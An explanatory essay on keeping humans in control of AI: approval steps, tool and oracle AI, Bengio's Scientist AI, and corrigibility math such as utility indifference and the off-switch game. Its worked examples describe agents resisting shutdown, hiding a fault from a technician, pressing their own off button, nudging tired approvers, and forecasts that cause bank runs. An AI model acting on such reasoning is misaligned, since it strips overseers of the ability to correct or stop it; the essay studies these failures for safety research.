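# Human-in-the-loop and subordinate AI designs, and the actors who do not adopt them

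## Ways to keep a human in control of an AI system

An AI system is under human control when a person decides what it does, or can at least stop it. Some proposed designs only let the system answer questions, some make it wait for permission, and some aim for a system that follows orders and lets its owners switch it off. One objection to all of them is that they restrain only the systems whose owners choose to use them. How much this matters depends on what each design lets a person prevent.

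### One task under five arrangements

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to find and patch faults in its network. According to the *UPGRADE* page of ARPA-H, a research agency of the US health department, health care technology can take over a year to patch at scale, while makers of consumer products need days or weeks. This is partly because hospitals can't easily take a device offline to test and patch it. ARPA-H announced more than $50 million for software that would probe a digital model of the hospital for weaknesses, find or write a patch, test it in the model and then install it on the real devices.

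Suppose the infusion pumps on an intensive-care ward have a fault that would let an intruder change doses, and patching it means restarting every pump. A technician is on duty.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who acts | What the person can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle: the system only answers questions | The technician | The technician | Any change to the pumps |
| Tool AI: the system calculates and displays options, and leaves every action to a person | The technician, choosing from the display | The technician | Any change to the pumps |
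| Human in the loop: the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it | The system proposes, the technician approves or refuses | The system | Any patch she refuses |
| Human on the loop: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene | The system | The system | The rest of a rollout that she sees going wrong |
| Full autonomy: the system acts and nobody approves or intervenes | The system, once the hospital has switched it on | The system | Nothing during the run |

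The oracle and the tool give the technician the same veto, but with an oracle she has to notice the problem herself, because it tells her nothing about the pumps unless she asks. Tool AI, which Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell popularised, would scan the network and lay out the choices: patch tonight, patch in batches, or disconnect the pumps from the network and wait. Some of the American money goes to something close to this. Northeastern University, one of the teams named in ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*, is building digital copies of hospital devices so that staff can see what a patch would do before they decide. Georgia Tech, under the same programme, wants to automate writing, testing and deploying fixes. Neither an oracle nor a tool protects the technician against a wrong answer, because she will install a bad patch herself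 if she believes the diagnosis behind it.

Companies already offer human-in-the-loop systems for fixing program code. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Security*, describes a system that scans code, checks its own findings and drafts a patch, and states that "Nothing ships without your approval." *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's patching agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, and that human researchers review every patch before it goes out. However, an approval step gives people control only over the actions it covers. If scans need no approval, a scan could crash an old pump before the technician had a chance to refuse it.

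A human on the loop, who monitors an AI system and can stop it, can prevent harm only by intervening in time. If the system is restarting infusion pumps and the first restart interrupts an infusion, the human can stop the system before it restarts the other pumps, but it is too late to prevent the first interruption.

An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps without approval for each one. Some people object to the word, including Margaryan (2025), whose *AI is not an agent* argues that all AI is a tool because machines lack forethought and intention and people should stay in control. That argument is about what AI is and how to regard it, whereas the table uses "tool" and "agent" as names for designs. A system that restarts pumps on its own is an agent in the table's sense, whether or not it has intentions.

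### How researchers classify these set-ups

The idea of dividing work between person and machine goes back at least to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he expected people to set the goals, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. His reason was performance rather than safety. He thought the partnership would do intellectual work far better than a person alone, but that it might be temporary. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, after an interim that might last 10 years or 500. Once a machine does better without a human, the performance argument for keeping one no longer applies, and only the safety argument remains.

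Engineers later turned the division of labour into scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, made for remote-controlled undersea work, through the car industry's levels of self-driving, to a recent five-level scale for AI agents.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. An operator directs everything, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over its tasks. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads, and may have no way to take over directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or before it does something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. To show the differences, the paper sketches how one agent,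 using the same model, software tools and computer at all five levels, would handle a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

These are sketches, not an experiment, but they support the main claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A developer can put a very capable model behind an approval step. It follows that someone else with the same model can leave the step out, though Feng and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

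Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort the set-ups by how much the person's answers can change the result. They model the software as a program T that can pause and put a query to a function f, where f stands for the person. (Computer scientists call f an "oracle", so in this paper the oracle is the human, which is the reverse of the usage above.) A query counts as real only if different answers leave the program with different sets of possible outputs. An emergency stop, which ends the run with no output, doesn't count. This gives three set-ups:

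- Trivial monitoring has no real queries. T computes a fixed function of its input, and the person can only let it finish or kill it.
- Endpoint action has exactly one real query, at the very end, and the person's answer is the output. In computability theory this is a many-one reduction.
- Involved interaction has more than one real query, possibly with no limit set in advance. This is a Turing reduction.

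In the hospital, accepting or refusing a single proposed patch is trivial monitoring, choosing among three patches is endpoint action, and working through the rollout ward by ward with the system is involved interaction. A plain approval button, which most people would call a human in the loop, therefore ranks as the weakest set-up that includes a person at all. Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety, because every real query also reveals something about what the software is doing. It can also be more practical, since answering 20 yes-or-no questions lets a person choose among as many options as a list with 2^20 entries, or about a million. The drawback is that if harm follows a long exchange, it is hard to tell whose decision caused it.

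This ranking measures influence over the result, which differs somewhat from power to prevent harm. A technician who can only reject patches can still stop a dangerous one from being installed on the pumps, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that such gatekeeping is a crucial safety role.

The boundary between a human on the loop and full autonomy is less clear than the scales suggest. Human Rights Watch (2013) described a human-on-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and fires under the oversight of an operator who can intervene, but it counted some of these weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. The same may be true of a technician who monitors several hundred pumps on one screen, or an observer who has only an off-switch. Claims about how common full autonomy is therefore depend on how much supervision counts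 as keeping a human on the loop. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This is more plausible if "fully autonomous" means doing all tasks without oversight, as it does on one scale in the compendium, than if it means doing a single task without oversight.

### Approval and obedience

The methods described so far limit what a system may do. A subordinate agent is instead disposed to follow the instructions of its principal (the person or organisation it works for) and to accept correction and shutdown. Researchers call this acceptance "corrigibility", and they use the term to mean that the system doesn't resist when the people in charge correct it or shut it down, and also helps them do so.

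A subordinate agent might patch every computer in a hospital overnight without asking for approval, but it stops when the technician tells it to, and it doesn't interfere with the monitoring she needs to know when to stop it. An agent without that disposition could do damage even if it needed approval for every action, for example by describing a risky patch in a way that leads a tired technician to approve it. Feng and colleagues list as an open problem the possibility that an agent whose objective conflicts with its user's might gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve risky actions.

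A hospital could have an approval step, an obedient agent, both or neither. The approval step is probably easier to check, because an auditor can test whether the software blocks an unapproved patch. A disposition to obey shows only in behaviour, and the behaviour that matters most is in situations nobody has tried yet. But a reliable disposition would still keep the agent obedient when the approver is asleep.

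Designing an AI system to obey a human, or to require human approval for each step, does not prevent harm when that human intends it, because an obedient system will also obey a criminal and a criminal will approve the steps the system proposes.

### Three ways human control can fail

Human control can fail because the design doesn't work as intended, because its adopter weakens it, or because others never adopt it.

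An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018 although a human was on the loop the whole time. It was the first recorded pedestrian death from a collision with a self-driving car. As Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the crash from the accident report, the car had driven itself for 19 minutes and given the driver nothing to do. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but misclassified the pedestrian for the next 4.1 seconds because Uber had not programmed it to recognise jaywalkers. It predicted a collision with 1.5 seconds left and warned the driver with 0.2 seconds left, which is about human reaction time. The driver, who had allegedly been watching a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. Chiodo and colleagues sort such failures into five categories (the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human and outside pressures) and find all five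 in this case, so the driver's inattention was only one of the failures.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can approve its actions one by one or let them through automatically. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported Anthropic's finding that new users automatically approve everything in about 20 percent of sessions, and that they grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would by default run in a mode where a classifier vets the agent's actions. Enterprise and API customers still have to opt in, which gives their administrators time to review the change. These changes weaken human control only in the narrow sense that a person approves fewer actions. A classifier might well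 catch more problems than a user who approves everything.

The hospital programme may also have drifted toward autonomy, though the evidence is thin. The 2024 call for proposals, quoted in Healthcare Brew's *A pro explains how to upgrade patch management in healthcare* (2024), was for a "semi-autonomous" platform, and the programme's page now describes an "autonomous" one. But the A in UPGRADE stood for "Autonomous" from the start, so the difference could just be loose wording.

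According to the non-adoption argument, a safe design cannot make the world safe if others can build the same capability without it. Anthropic says that research with its models turned up more than 500 new vulnerabilities in popular open-source programs, some of which experts had missed for decades. Defenders can use such findings to fix the programs, but an attacker with a comparable system could use similar findings to break in, and an approval step at the hospital would not slow the attacker down.

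Most of the dispute over human control is about actors who do not adopt it, because a better-engineered approval step does not fix that. A firm that loosens its controls far enough also becomes a non-adopter, and if it gains by doing so, its competitors have a reason to follow.

### Who leaves the human out

A non-adopter is any organisation or person who runs a capable system without the human control in question, whether from malice, haste or disagreement. Non-adopters who intend harm, or who accept a serious risk of it to others, are rogue actors. (A "rogue AI" is a system that no person controls.) Non-adopters differ in their aims and in the resources they can get, so grouping them together makes the problem look more uniform than it is.

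The careless firm is the mildest case. A hospital chain, for example, might turn off the approval step because patches keep piling up in the queue. It means no harm, and it buys its system from a vendor, so the vendor's default settings or a regulator could probably get it to restore the step. A firm under competitive pressure is harder to influence. It may understand the risk, or sincerely dispute it, and remove human approval because it is slow. It may also be able to train its own model, in which case no vendor's defaults would apply. Still, it might keep human approval if it could be sure that its rivals would too.

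States can reason about each other in the same way, but they have far more money and no authority above them to enforce a bargain. This worry motivates one of the more drastic remedies in the literature, a "pivotal act", which is a single use of a powerful AI that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one.

A criminal group wants the harm or doesn't mind it, so persuasion is useless. But it is unlikely to be able to train a leading model, so it has to rent, steal or download one. It can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released the trained parameters for anyone to run and modify. The lone user of such a model has the fewest resources of the actors discussed here and might have any motive, including curiosity. But the developer can't take the model back, and nobody else can see whether there is an approval step on the user's machine. Governments can set a compute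 threshold, a limit or duty that applies above a certain amount of computation for training or running a model. This could catch a firm or a state doing a very large training run, but it would probably miss one person running a finished model at home.

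## The case for AI that answers but does not act

Whether others adopt a design matters only if the design is safe and useful. Supporters of AI that answers but does not act think it can be both. They argue that someone who gets excellent advice can do much of what an agent would have done for her, and that a system with no goals of its own has no reason to mislead her. Critics doubt that such a system would stay free of goals, and think it might still steer people through its answers even if it could not act.

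### Karnofsky's Google Maps

Karnofsky worked out his version in 2011, in a phone call and a series of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Their edited transcript is *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn worried about a machine that would improve itself until nobody could control it. Karnofsky asked why such a machine should act at all. He pictured something like Google Maps and wrote it out as a short program:

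1. Work out what the user wants.
2. For each possible action, predict the outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score each outcome by how well it fits what the user wants, and keep the best.
4. Report the best action, in a display that lets the user explore its consequences.

Only the prediction step, he thought, would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

A year later he turned this into a public criticism of the Singularity Institute, which worked on making future AI "friendly" by giving it safe goals. In the part of his essay reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he compares the instructions for a tool with those for an agent. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what the action would cause along the way and which other actions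 score well, while the agent carries out the action. As a tool, Google Maps scores routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no goal that would be served by her taking the route, so there is no reason to expect it to trick her.

Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate scoring possible actions from taking one, they can build software that only does the scoring, and that nearly all existing software allows this. Even Watson, IBM's quiz-show program, could list its top answers with their scores. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence itself involves listing and scoring actions before taking one. A tool that only scores options could still misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive people deliberately.

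He had answers to the objections he'd heard. If developers wanted a tool to improve itself, they could run the process for a set number of rounds and get a better tool. If the tool needed more data, it could display that as a suggestion instead of collecting the data itself. He thought people who might build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals would ignore safety theory too, so security measures would be needed to stop them.

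Tallinn worried about the prediction step. He asked what the system would do with a very hard question, such as whether a program ever halts, and what would guarantee that searching for an answer had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky didn't see how his machine could try to acquire more hardware, since it would only run fixed algorithms on the hardware it already had. Tallinn suspected that the proposal was either a narrow AI, safe because it fell well below human level at something crucial, or a full oracle that seemed safe because he and Karnofsky were imagining only narrow uses for it.

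### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied in 2012 that a tool this capable would need mostly the same safety research as an agent. Both need a model of the world, and someone has to specify where the user is in that model and what counts as a good result for her. He acknowledged that one part of the work would be unnecessary if the tool never rewrote its own code, but the rest would remain.

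Yudkowsky's strongest point was that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, not a program. Google Maps doesn't check every route, and a general planner certainly couldn't check every action. It would need shortcuts, and the plans it found would depend on those shortcuts as well as on the user's wishes. His example was Rubik's Cube. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20. A machine that could beat humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, which finding a driving route doesn't require.

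People may also be unable to check the result that the system displays. If a planner reports that a certain DNA sequence will make a protein that cures cancer, no human may be able to confirm that the protein folds as predicted. The designers could try to reward the system for answers that people understand and that work out well, but Yudkowsky used a commenter's example to show how this might go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that he will soon die of it, with 99.999 percent reliability. He then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

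Karnofsky's program wouldn't do this as written, because it scores actions, not the wording of its report. But AI companies do score wording when they tune chatbots to the preferences of human raters. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the resulting systems tend to be more sycophantic than truthful.

Karnofsky had complained that nobody at the institute had addressed tool AI. Yudkowsky replied that it was one of many supposedly obvious solutions, and that pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky hadn't thought it obvious. He also denied that software naturally makes suggestions to people, since cars apply stability control without the driver's approval and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He thought that choosing between safer designs was a job for full-time specialists, who would have to work out exactly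 what is gained when a plan goes through a human. He admitted that he hadn't got far in working this out precisely himself.

Karnofsky saw no clear way to settle the dispute, since both men were guessing about a technology whose details nobody knew. He still thought ordinary software development, with its cycle of building and testing, was likely to be safer and faster than working out a theory of friendliness first. If so, safety would depend mostly on how careful and competent the developers were, and it was unclear what outside specialists would add. He granted that the institute couldn't answer every critique, but he expected it to anticipate the stronger ones.

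By then Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were largely arguing about whether people can see what a powerful program is doing. Yudkowsky pointed to the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be hard to find out why it made any single recommendation. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good interfaces for finding that out.

Yudkowsky looks closer to the truth on this point, because nobody can by default read a modern neural network's reasons off its internal numbers, as Bengio and colleagues note. But Karnofsky was right that the execution step can be left out. A language model that has only learned to continue text produces more text, and it pursues a goal only when someone writes the goal into the prompt and adds code that carries out the output. This also weakens his proposal, because adding the step is about as easy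 as leaving it out, and the writer Gwern Branwen later argued that people would have strong reasons to add it.

### Oracles and services

Karnofsky insisted that his tool was not an oracle. He took "oracle" to mean an agent with drives, confined by people who hope to control it, and he thought that Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had assumed this in their 2012 paper on oracle AI. They examined ways to control a system that acts only by answering questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. If an oracle is any system confined to answering questions, as in the hospital example, it need not have drives, so the important question is whether its training gives it any.

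In 2019, the engineer K. Eric Drexler suggested that very broad capability could come from a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task, with no single agent in charge. One service might scan a hospital's software for faults, another write patches and a third test them, and none would pursue any long-term aim for the hospital. Some services would help to develop new ones, so AI progress could speed up as AI took over more of the research. Drexler expected this speedup to happen across many systems rather than inside one machine rewriting itself.

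Unlike Karnofsky's tool, a service may act, as long as it stays within its task. Its safety comes from the limits on that task, and it is less clear what happens when someone connects a few hundred services and lets them call one another. Bengio and colleagues think people might safely operate narrow agents whose abilities are limited enough, but warn that narrow systems could collude.

### How Scientist AI would work

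Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, has proposed the most detailed design of this kind. It is mainly a plan for training the prediction step, the part that worried Tallinn, to have no goals.

Bengio and colleagues break agency into three parts: intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do) and goal-directedness. They claim that an AI needs all three to cause a dangerous loss of control, so removing one should prevent most such cases. Scientist AI is designed to have no goals, and its only action is to output probabilities. The researchers call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when nothing in the evidence requires it. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to sort pictures by fitting the evidence has no such preference, but it acquires one if its makers arbitrarily give one category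 double weight.

The design has two main components. The first is a world model, which produces theories about what causes what and gives each theory a probability. For a theory T and data D, the rule is

P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L(T)) × P(D | T)

where L(T) is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. The first factor, called the prior, favours short theories. The second, the likelihood, favours theories that would have led one to expect the data. The second component is an inference machine, which answers a question X by averaging over the theories:

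P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Suppose two theories explain past failures of the infusion pumps equally well and are equally short. The first gives the new patch a 1 percent chance of interrupting an infusion, and the second gives it a 41 percent chance. A system that settled on the first theory would give the technician an estimate of 1 percent. Scientist AI would average the two and give her 21 percent, because it has no grounds for preferring either theory. Ordinary training often produces a network that relies entirely on one of several equally good explanations, which Bengio and colleagues consider a safety hazard in itself.

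The world model also separates "someone wrote X" from "X is true". If the pump's manufacturer states that the patch is safe, the system records as a fact only that the manufacturer stated it. The system must still infer whether the patch is safe, and the manufacturer's wish to sell pumps is one possible cause of the statement. A language model learns to continue such statements as a human would, so it can pick up human aims along with human knowledge. Scientist AI would instead have to explain why people make these statements.

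Nobody can add up every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. It would train partly on synthetic examples generated by the world model, much as a Go program learns from games against itself. For any consistent query there is one correct probability given the world model, and more computing power should bring the network closer to it. But the network is guaranteed to reach that probability only in the limit of infinite computing power. With a finite amount, it could miss a good theory altogether. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter.

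Several further restrictions are meant to keep the system from developing goals. It has no memory between queries, so asking the same thing twice gives the same result and no plan can carry over. Its training objective depends only on a fixed dataset and the prior, so nothing that happens after someone reads an answer affects the network's parameters. Users can also ask counterfactual questions, which stipulate that the answer will have no effect, for example because someone deletes it immediately.

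The system should also refuse questions with impossible premises. A conditional probability is calculated by dividing by the probability of the premise, so an impossible premise gives zero divided by zero. Any answer then satisfies the training objective equally well, so a hidden preference could determine what the system says.

### Ten bits of hidden agenda

A theory in the world model could contain an agenda, such as "describe the world accurately, except when a false answer would help this system spread". Bengio and colleagues argue that the prior gives such a theory a lower probability, because the agenda takes extra bits to write down. Ten extra bits divide the prior by 2^10, or 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would probably need many more than ten. The agenda would also tend to make the theory's predictions worse, and planning a takeover would use computing power that the network needs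 for its ordinary work.

This makes any particular agenda unlikely, but it doesn't rule agendas out. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, so if every one encoded some agenda, together they would carry as much prior weight as the honest theory. Most strings would be meaningless, but nobody has counted how many are not. Evidence can also outweigh the prior. A theory that starts 1,024 times less likely than the honest one becomes equally likely after ten independent observations if it makes each of them twice as probable as the honest theory does. The number of bits also depends on the language used to write the theories, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to choose it.

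A bigger gap, I would suggest to any engineer building this, is one that the arithmetic doesn't touch.

The prior applies to the theories, but the answers come from a neural network that only approximates them, so the network may be dishonest even when the theory is short and honest. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this threat needs more research.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous network, meaning a predictor that would probably cause harm even with a safety check on its answers. They argue that serious harm would require the predictor to understate danger in a coordinated way across many queries. If it had to do so on 20 queries, and each error had an independent chance of one in ten, the probability would be 1 in 10^20. The errors might not be independent, because one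 learned bias could produce all 20. They reply that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so such a bias could arise only by accident.

They use this to prove an upper limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the non-profit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, describes the chance as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. The proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and that training doesn't happen to concentrate on them. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse or errors caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures safety against what the data could reveal, so it doesn't count hazards that can't be inferred from the data.

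The safety check withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. Going from a 1 percent to a 2 percent chance of harm, for example, raises the natural log-odds by about 0.7. Harm that is equally likely without the answer doesn't count against releasing it.

### Answers that change what they predict

An oracle's answers affect the world because people act on them. Suppose an oracle forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it announces 5 percent, depositors stay calm, and the chance of failure is 5 percent. If it announces 99 percent, they all withdraw their money, and the chance is 99 percent. Either forecast is correct once people have heard it, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle should give.

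Rewarding the oracle for accuracy makes this worse. The expected squared error of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.0099 for the panic forecast. A system trained to minimise the error of its published forecasts would therefore do better by causing the bank run. It could do this without malice or any ability to act beyond printing a number. Bengio and colleagues accept that an oracle with real-world goals could be dangerous in this way, even if its only goal were long-run accuracy.

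Scientist AI's training does not reward the system for causing a bank run, because nobody scores it on what happens after it publishes a forecast. Two different forecasts could still be correct, since predicting that the bank will fail could cause the run that makes it fail, and the bank could survive if the forecast says it will. A counterfactual query is meant to leave only one correct answer by asking how likely the bank is to fail if nobody ever reads the forecast.

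A forecast made on the assumption that no one will read it can become wrong once people do. If the system gives a 30 percent chance of a bank run on that assumption, publishing the figure might start the run, even if the figure was right for the case in which no one read it. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest that a second copy of the system check whether revealing the answer would cause harm. This seems sensible for bank runs, but someone still has to decide what to do with a true warning that people need and that will also cause a panic. The assumption that no one will read the forecast must also be consistent with the information the system already has, or the system will again be reasoning from an impossible premise.

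A prediction can also make itself false. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any program that labels every agent safe or unsafe must mislabel at least one. The proof constructs an agent that runs the program on itself, then behaves dangerously if the label is "safe" and safely if it is "unsafe". This matters because Bengio wants to use Scientist AI to check what agents propose to do. The proof doesn't show that such a checker would fail often. A cautious checker could also label this agent unsafe and block it, in which case its mistake would be a false alarm.

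This kind of checker would probably be one safeguard among several. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. In that example, Scientist AI supervises the agent by estimating the consequences, alongside independent verification and operational controls. In the hospital, the predictor could warn the technician that a patch was risky, and a separate test on a digital copy of the pump could check whether the warning was right.

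### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. Its funding was $30 million according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* and $40 million according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, possibly because one figure is in American dollars and the other in Canadian. Its backers include Tallinn, who had questioned Karnofsky's prediction function 14 years earlier. The Canadian and German governments have since committed C$300 million for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

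In the short term, the researchers would fine-tune an existing language model to estimate the risk of a proposed action and explain its estimate. This is quicker, but the model has already learned to imitate people, which the full design is supposed to avoid. In the long term, they would train a system from scratch. According to TRT World, Bengio told *The Guardian* that he wanted to demonstrate the method on open-source models first, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. He considers that scale essential because a system that checks an agent should be at least as smart as the agent.

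Researchers have tested some parts of the design. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which neural networks generated causal theories and sampled them roughly in proportion to their probability. But those theories were short and each covered a single field, and nobody had yet shown that the method works at the scale of a leading AI system. The 2026 paper is a mathematical argument. It lists requirements for a central component, the software that would sort claims from facts, but does not provide a completed algorithm.

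Bengio has become much more optimistic. HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*, reporting an interview he gave to *Fortune*, says that he is now very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals, and that a series of ideas convinced him, not a single discovery. His record gives his confidence some weight, but the ideas still need to be tested on a large trained system. A useful test would check whether the predictor stays honest on questions where a false answer would change what people do, and whether it is as accurate as a conventional model of similar size.

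Even a successful test would only show that the predictor has no goals of its own. In 2011 Tallinn imagined someone connecting Karnofsky's tool to a simple "master" program that would repeatedly query it about which data to send to the internet in order to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a human using it to gain control of the world.

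Scientist AI has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn their system into an agent, on purpose or by accident. The user could ask it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, have other software carry out the answer, and feed the system's outputs and any new observations into the next query. Bengio and colleagues also think that a safe agent may one day be needed to defend against a rogue one.

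## The case for AI agents that obey and can be stopped

If a little extra code can turn a careful predictor into an agent, people will probably build agents. Some researchers would therefore rather make those agents safe than hope that nobody builds them. They want the agents to be subordinate, so that people can still correct them or switch them off, but it is hard to give a capable system a reason to allow this.

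### Why an agent might resist the off switch

Suppose the hospital's agent has one goal, to patch every device by morning. If the technician switches it off at midnight, it will patch fewer devices, so it has a reason to stay on, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The agent also has a reason to resist being given a new goal, because then it wouldn't finish the patching either.

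Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to describe an agent without this incentive in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). The paper says a corrigible agent must accept correction and shutdown, and must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also repair a broken off switch, or at least report it, and any new agents it builds must be corrigible too. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines corrigibility more briefly as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

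Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to solve this problem by penalising the agent for deceiving people or blocking the off switch, because an agent that still gains by deceiving people will look for a kind of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil.

They studied a small version of the problem, in which the programmers score the agent's ordinary work by one rule and its behaviour after someone presses the button by another. It is hard to decide what score shutting down should get. Suppose the hospital agent scores 10 for a full night's patching, and there is a 50 percent chance that the technician will press the button. The agent could cut that chance to 10 percent by hiding a fault from her, but the lost work would reduce its patching score to 9. If shutting down scores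 nothing, honesty has an expected score of 5 and hiding the fault has 8.1. Hiding the fault has the higher expected score whenever shutting down scores less than 7.75.

A large reward for shutting down instead gives the agent a reason to bring about its own shutdown. If it could raise the chance of shutdown to 90 percent by breaking something, also losing 1 point, it would gain by doing so once shutting down scored more than 10.25. Between 7.75 and 10.25 the agent gains nothing by interfering in either direction, but this range narrows as the penalty for interfering shrinks. Shutting down must score exactly 10, the same as carrying on, for the agent to have no reason to interfere however small the penalty.

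### Compensating the agent for being switched off

Nobody can fix that number in advance, because the agent's prospects change as it works. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method adapted from Armstrong, called utility indifference, that keeps adjusting it. After a shutdown the agent receives its shutdown score plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | button not pressed, a] − E[U_S | button pressed, a]

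Here a is the action the agent took beforehand, U_N scores ordinary work, U_S scores shutting down, and E is the expected value. The correction adds the score the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. The agent then has no reason, in this simple sense, to use resources to make the button more or less likely to be pressed, and it does shut down when someone presses it.

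But the same correction removes any reason to preserve the off switch. Suppose the hospital agent writes a smaller program to restart the pumps, and giving that program an off switch would take a minute. The agent won't spend the minute, because if someone later presses the button and the smaller program keeps running, the correction makes up for the loss.

The correction can also make the agent press its own button. Suppose an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it only watches. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10, and the agent would receive 10 in compensation on tails. A more powerful agent might do something destructive whenever its plans went badly, to get people to switch it off.

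Soares and colleagues concluded that no known scoring rule met all their requirements. They also found it hard to define "off". An agent that stops as soon as someone presses the button could leave half the hospital's pumps in the middle of a restart, but one that deals with the pumps first has to keep running after the button is pressed.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) claims to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version without losing performance. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could block a correction at no cost, and it receives that reward when it accepts the correction. An extended version covers new agents that the agent creates, which addresses the problem of the smaller program. The experiments were in gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares, so they don't show whether developers could train a leading model this way.

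### The off-switch game

Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley instead wanted the agent to value the off switch as a source of information about what the human wants. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off is worth 0.

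A human who always decides correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U,0)] on average. Without the human, the robot can only choose between acting and switching itself off, and the better of these is worth max(E[U],0). Waiting is never worse:

E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U],0)

Asking a human first is strictly better than acting at once if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. For example, suppose a patch is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Installing it at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the agent asks a faultless technician, she approves the patch if it is good and rejects it if it is bad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

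The technician may make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the patch is good or bad, she blocks some good patches and lets some bad ones through, and asking her is worth 6 − 10e. Asking is better than acting without her approval only if e is below 0.4.

That threshold equals the agent's own chance of being wrong. An agent that was 99 percent sure the patch was good would gain by asking only if the technician erred less than 1 percent of the time. An agent therefore has less reason to ask its principal when it knows that it is much better informed than she is.

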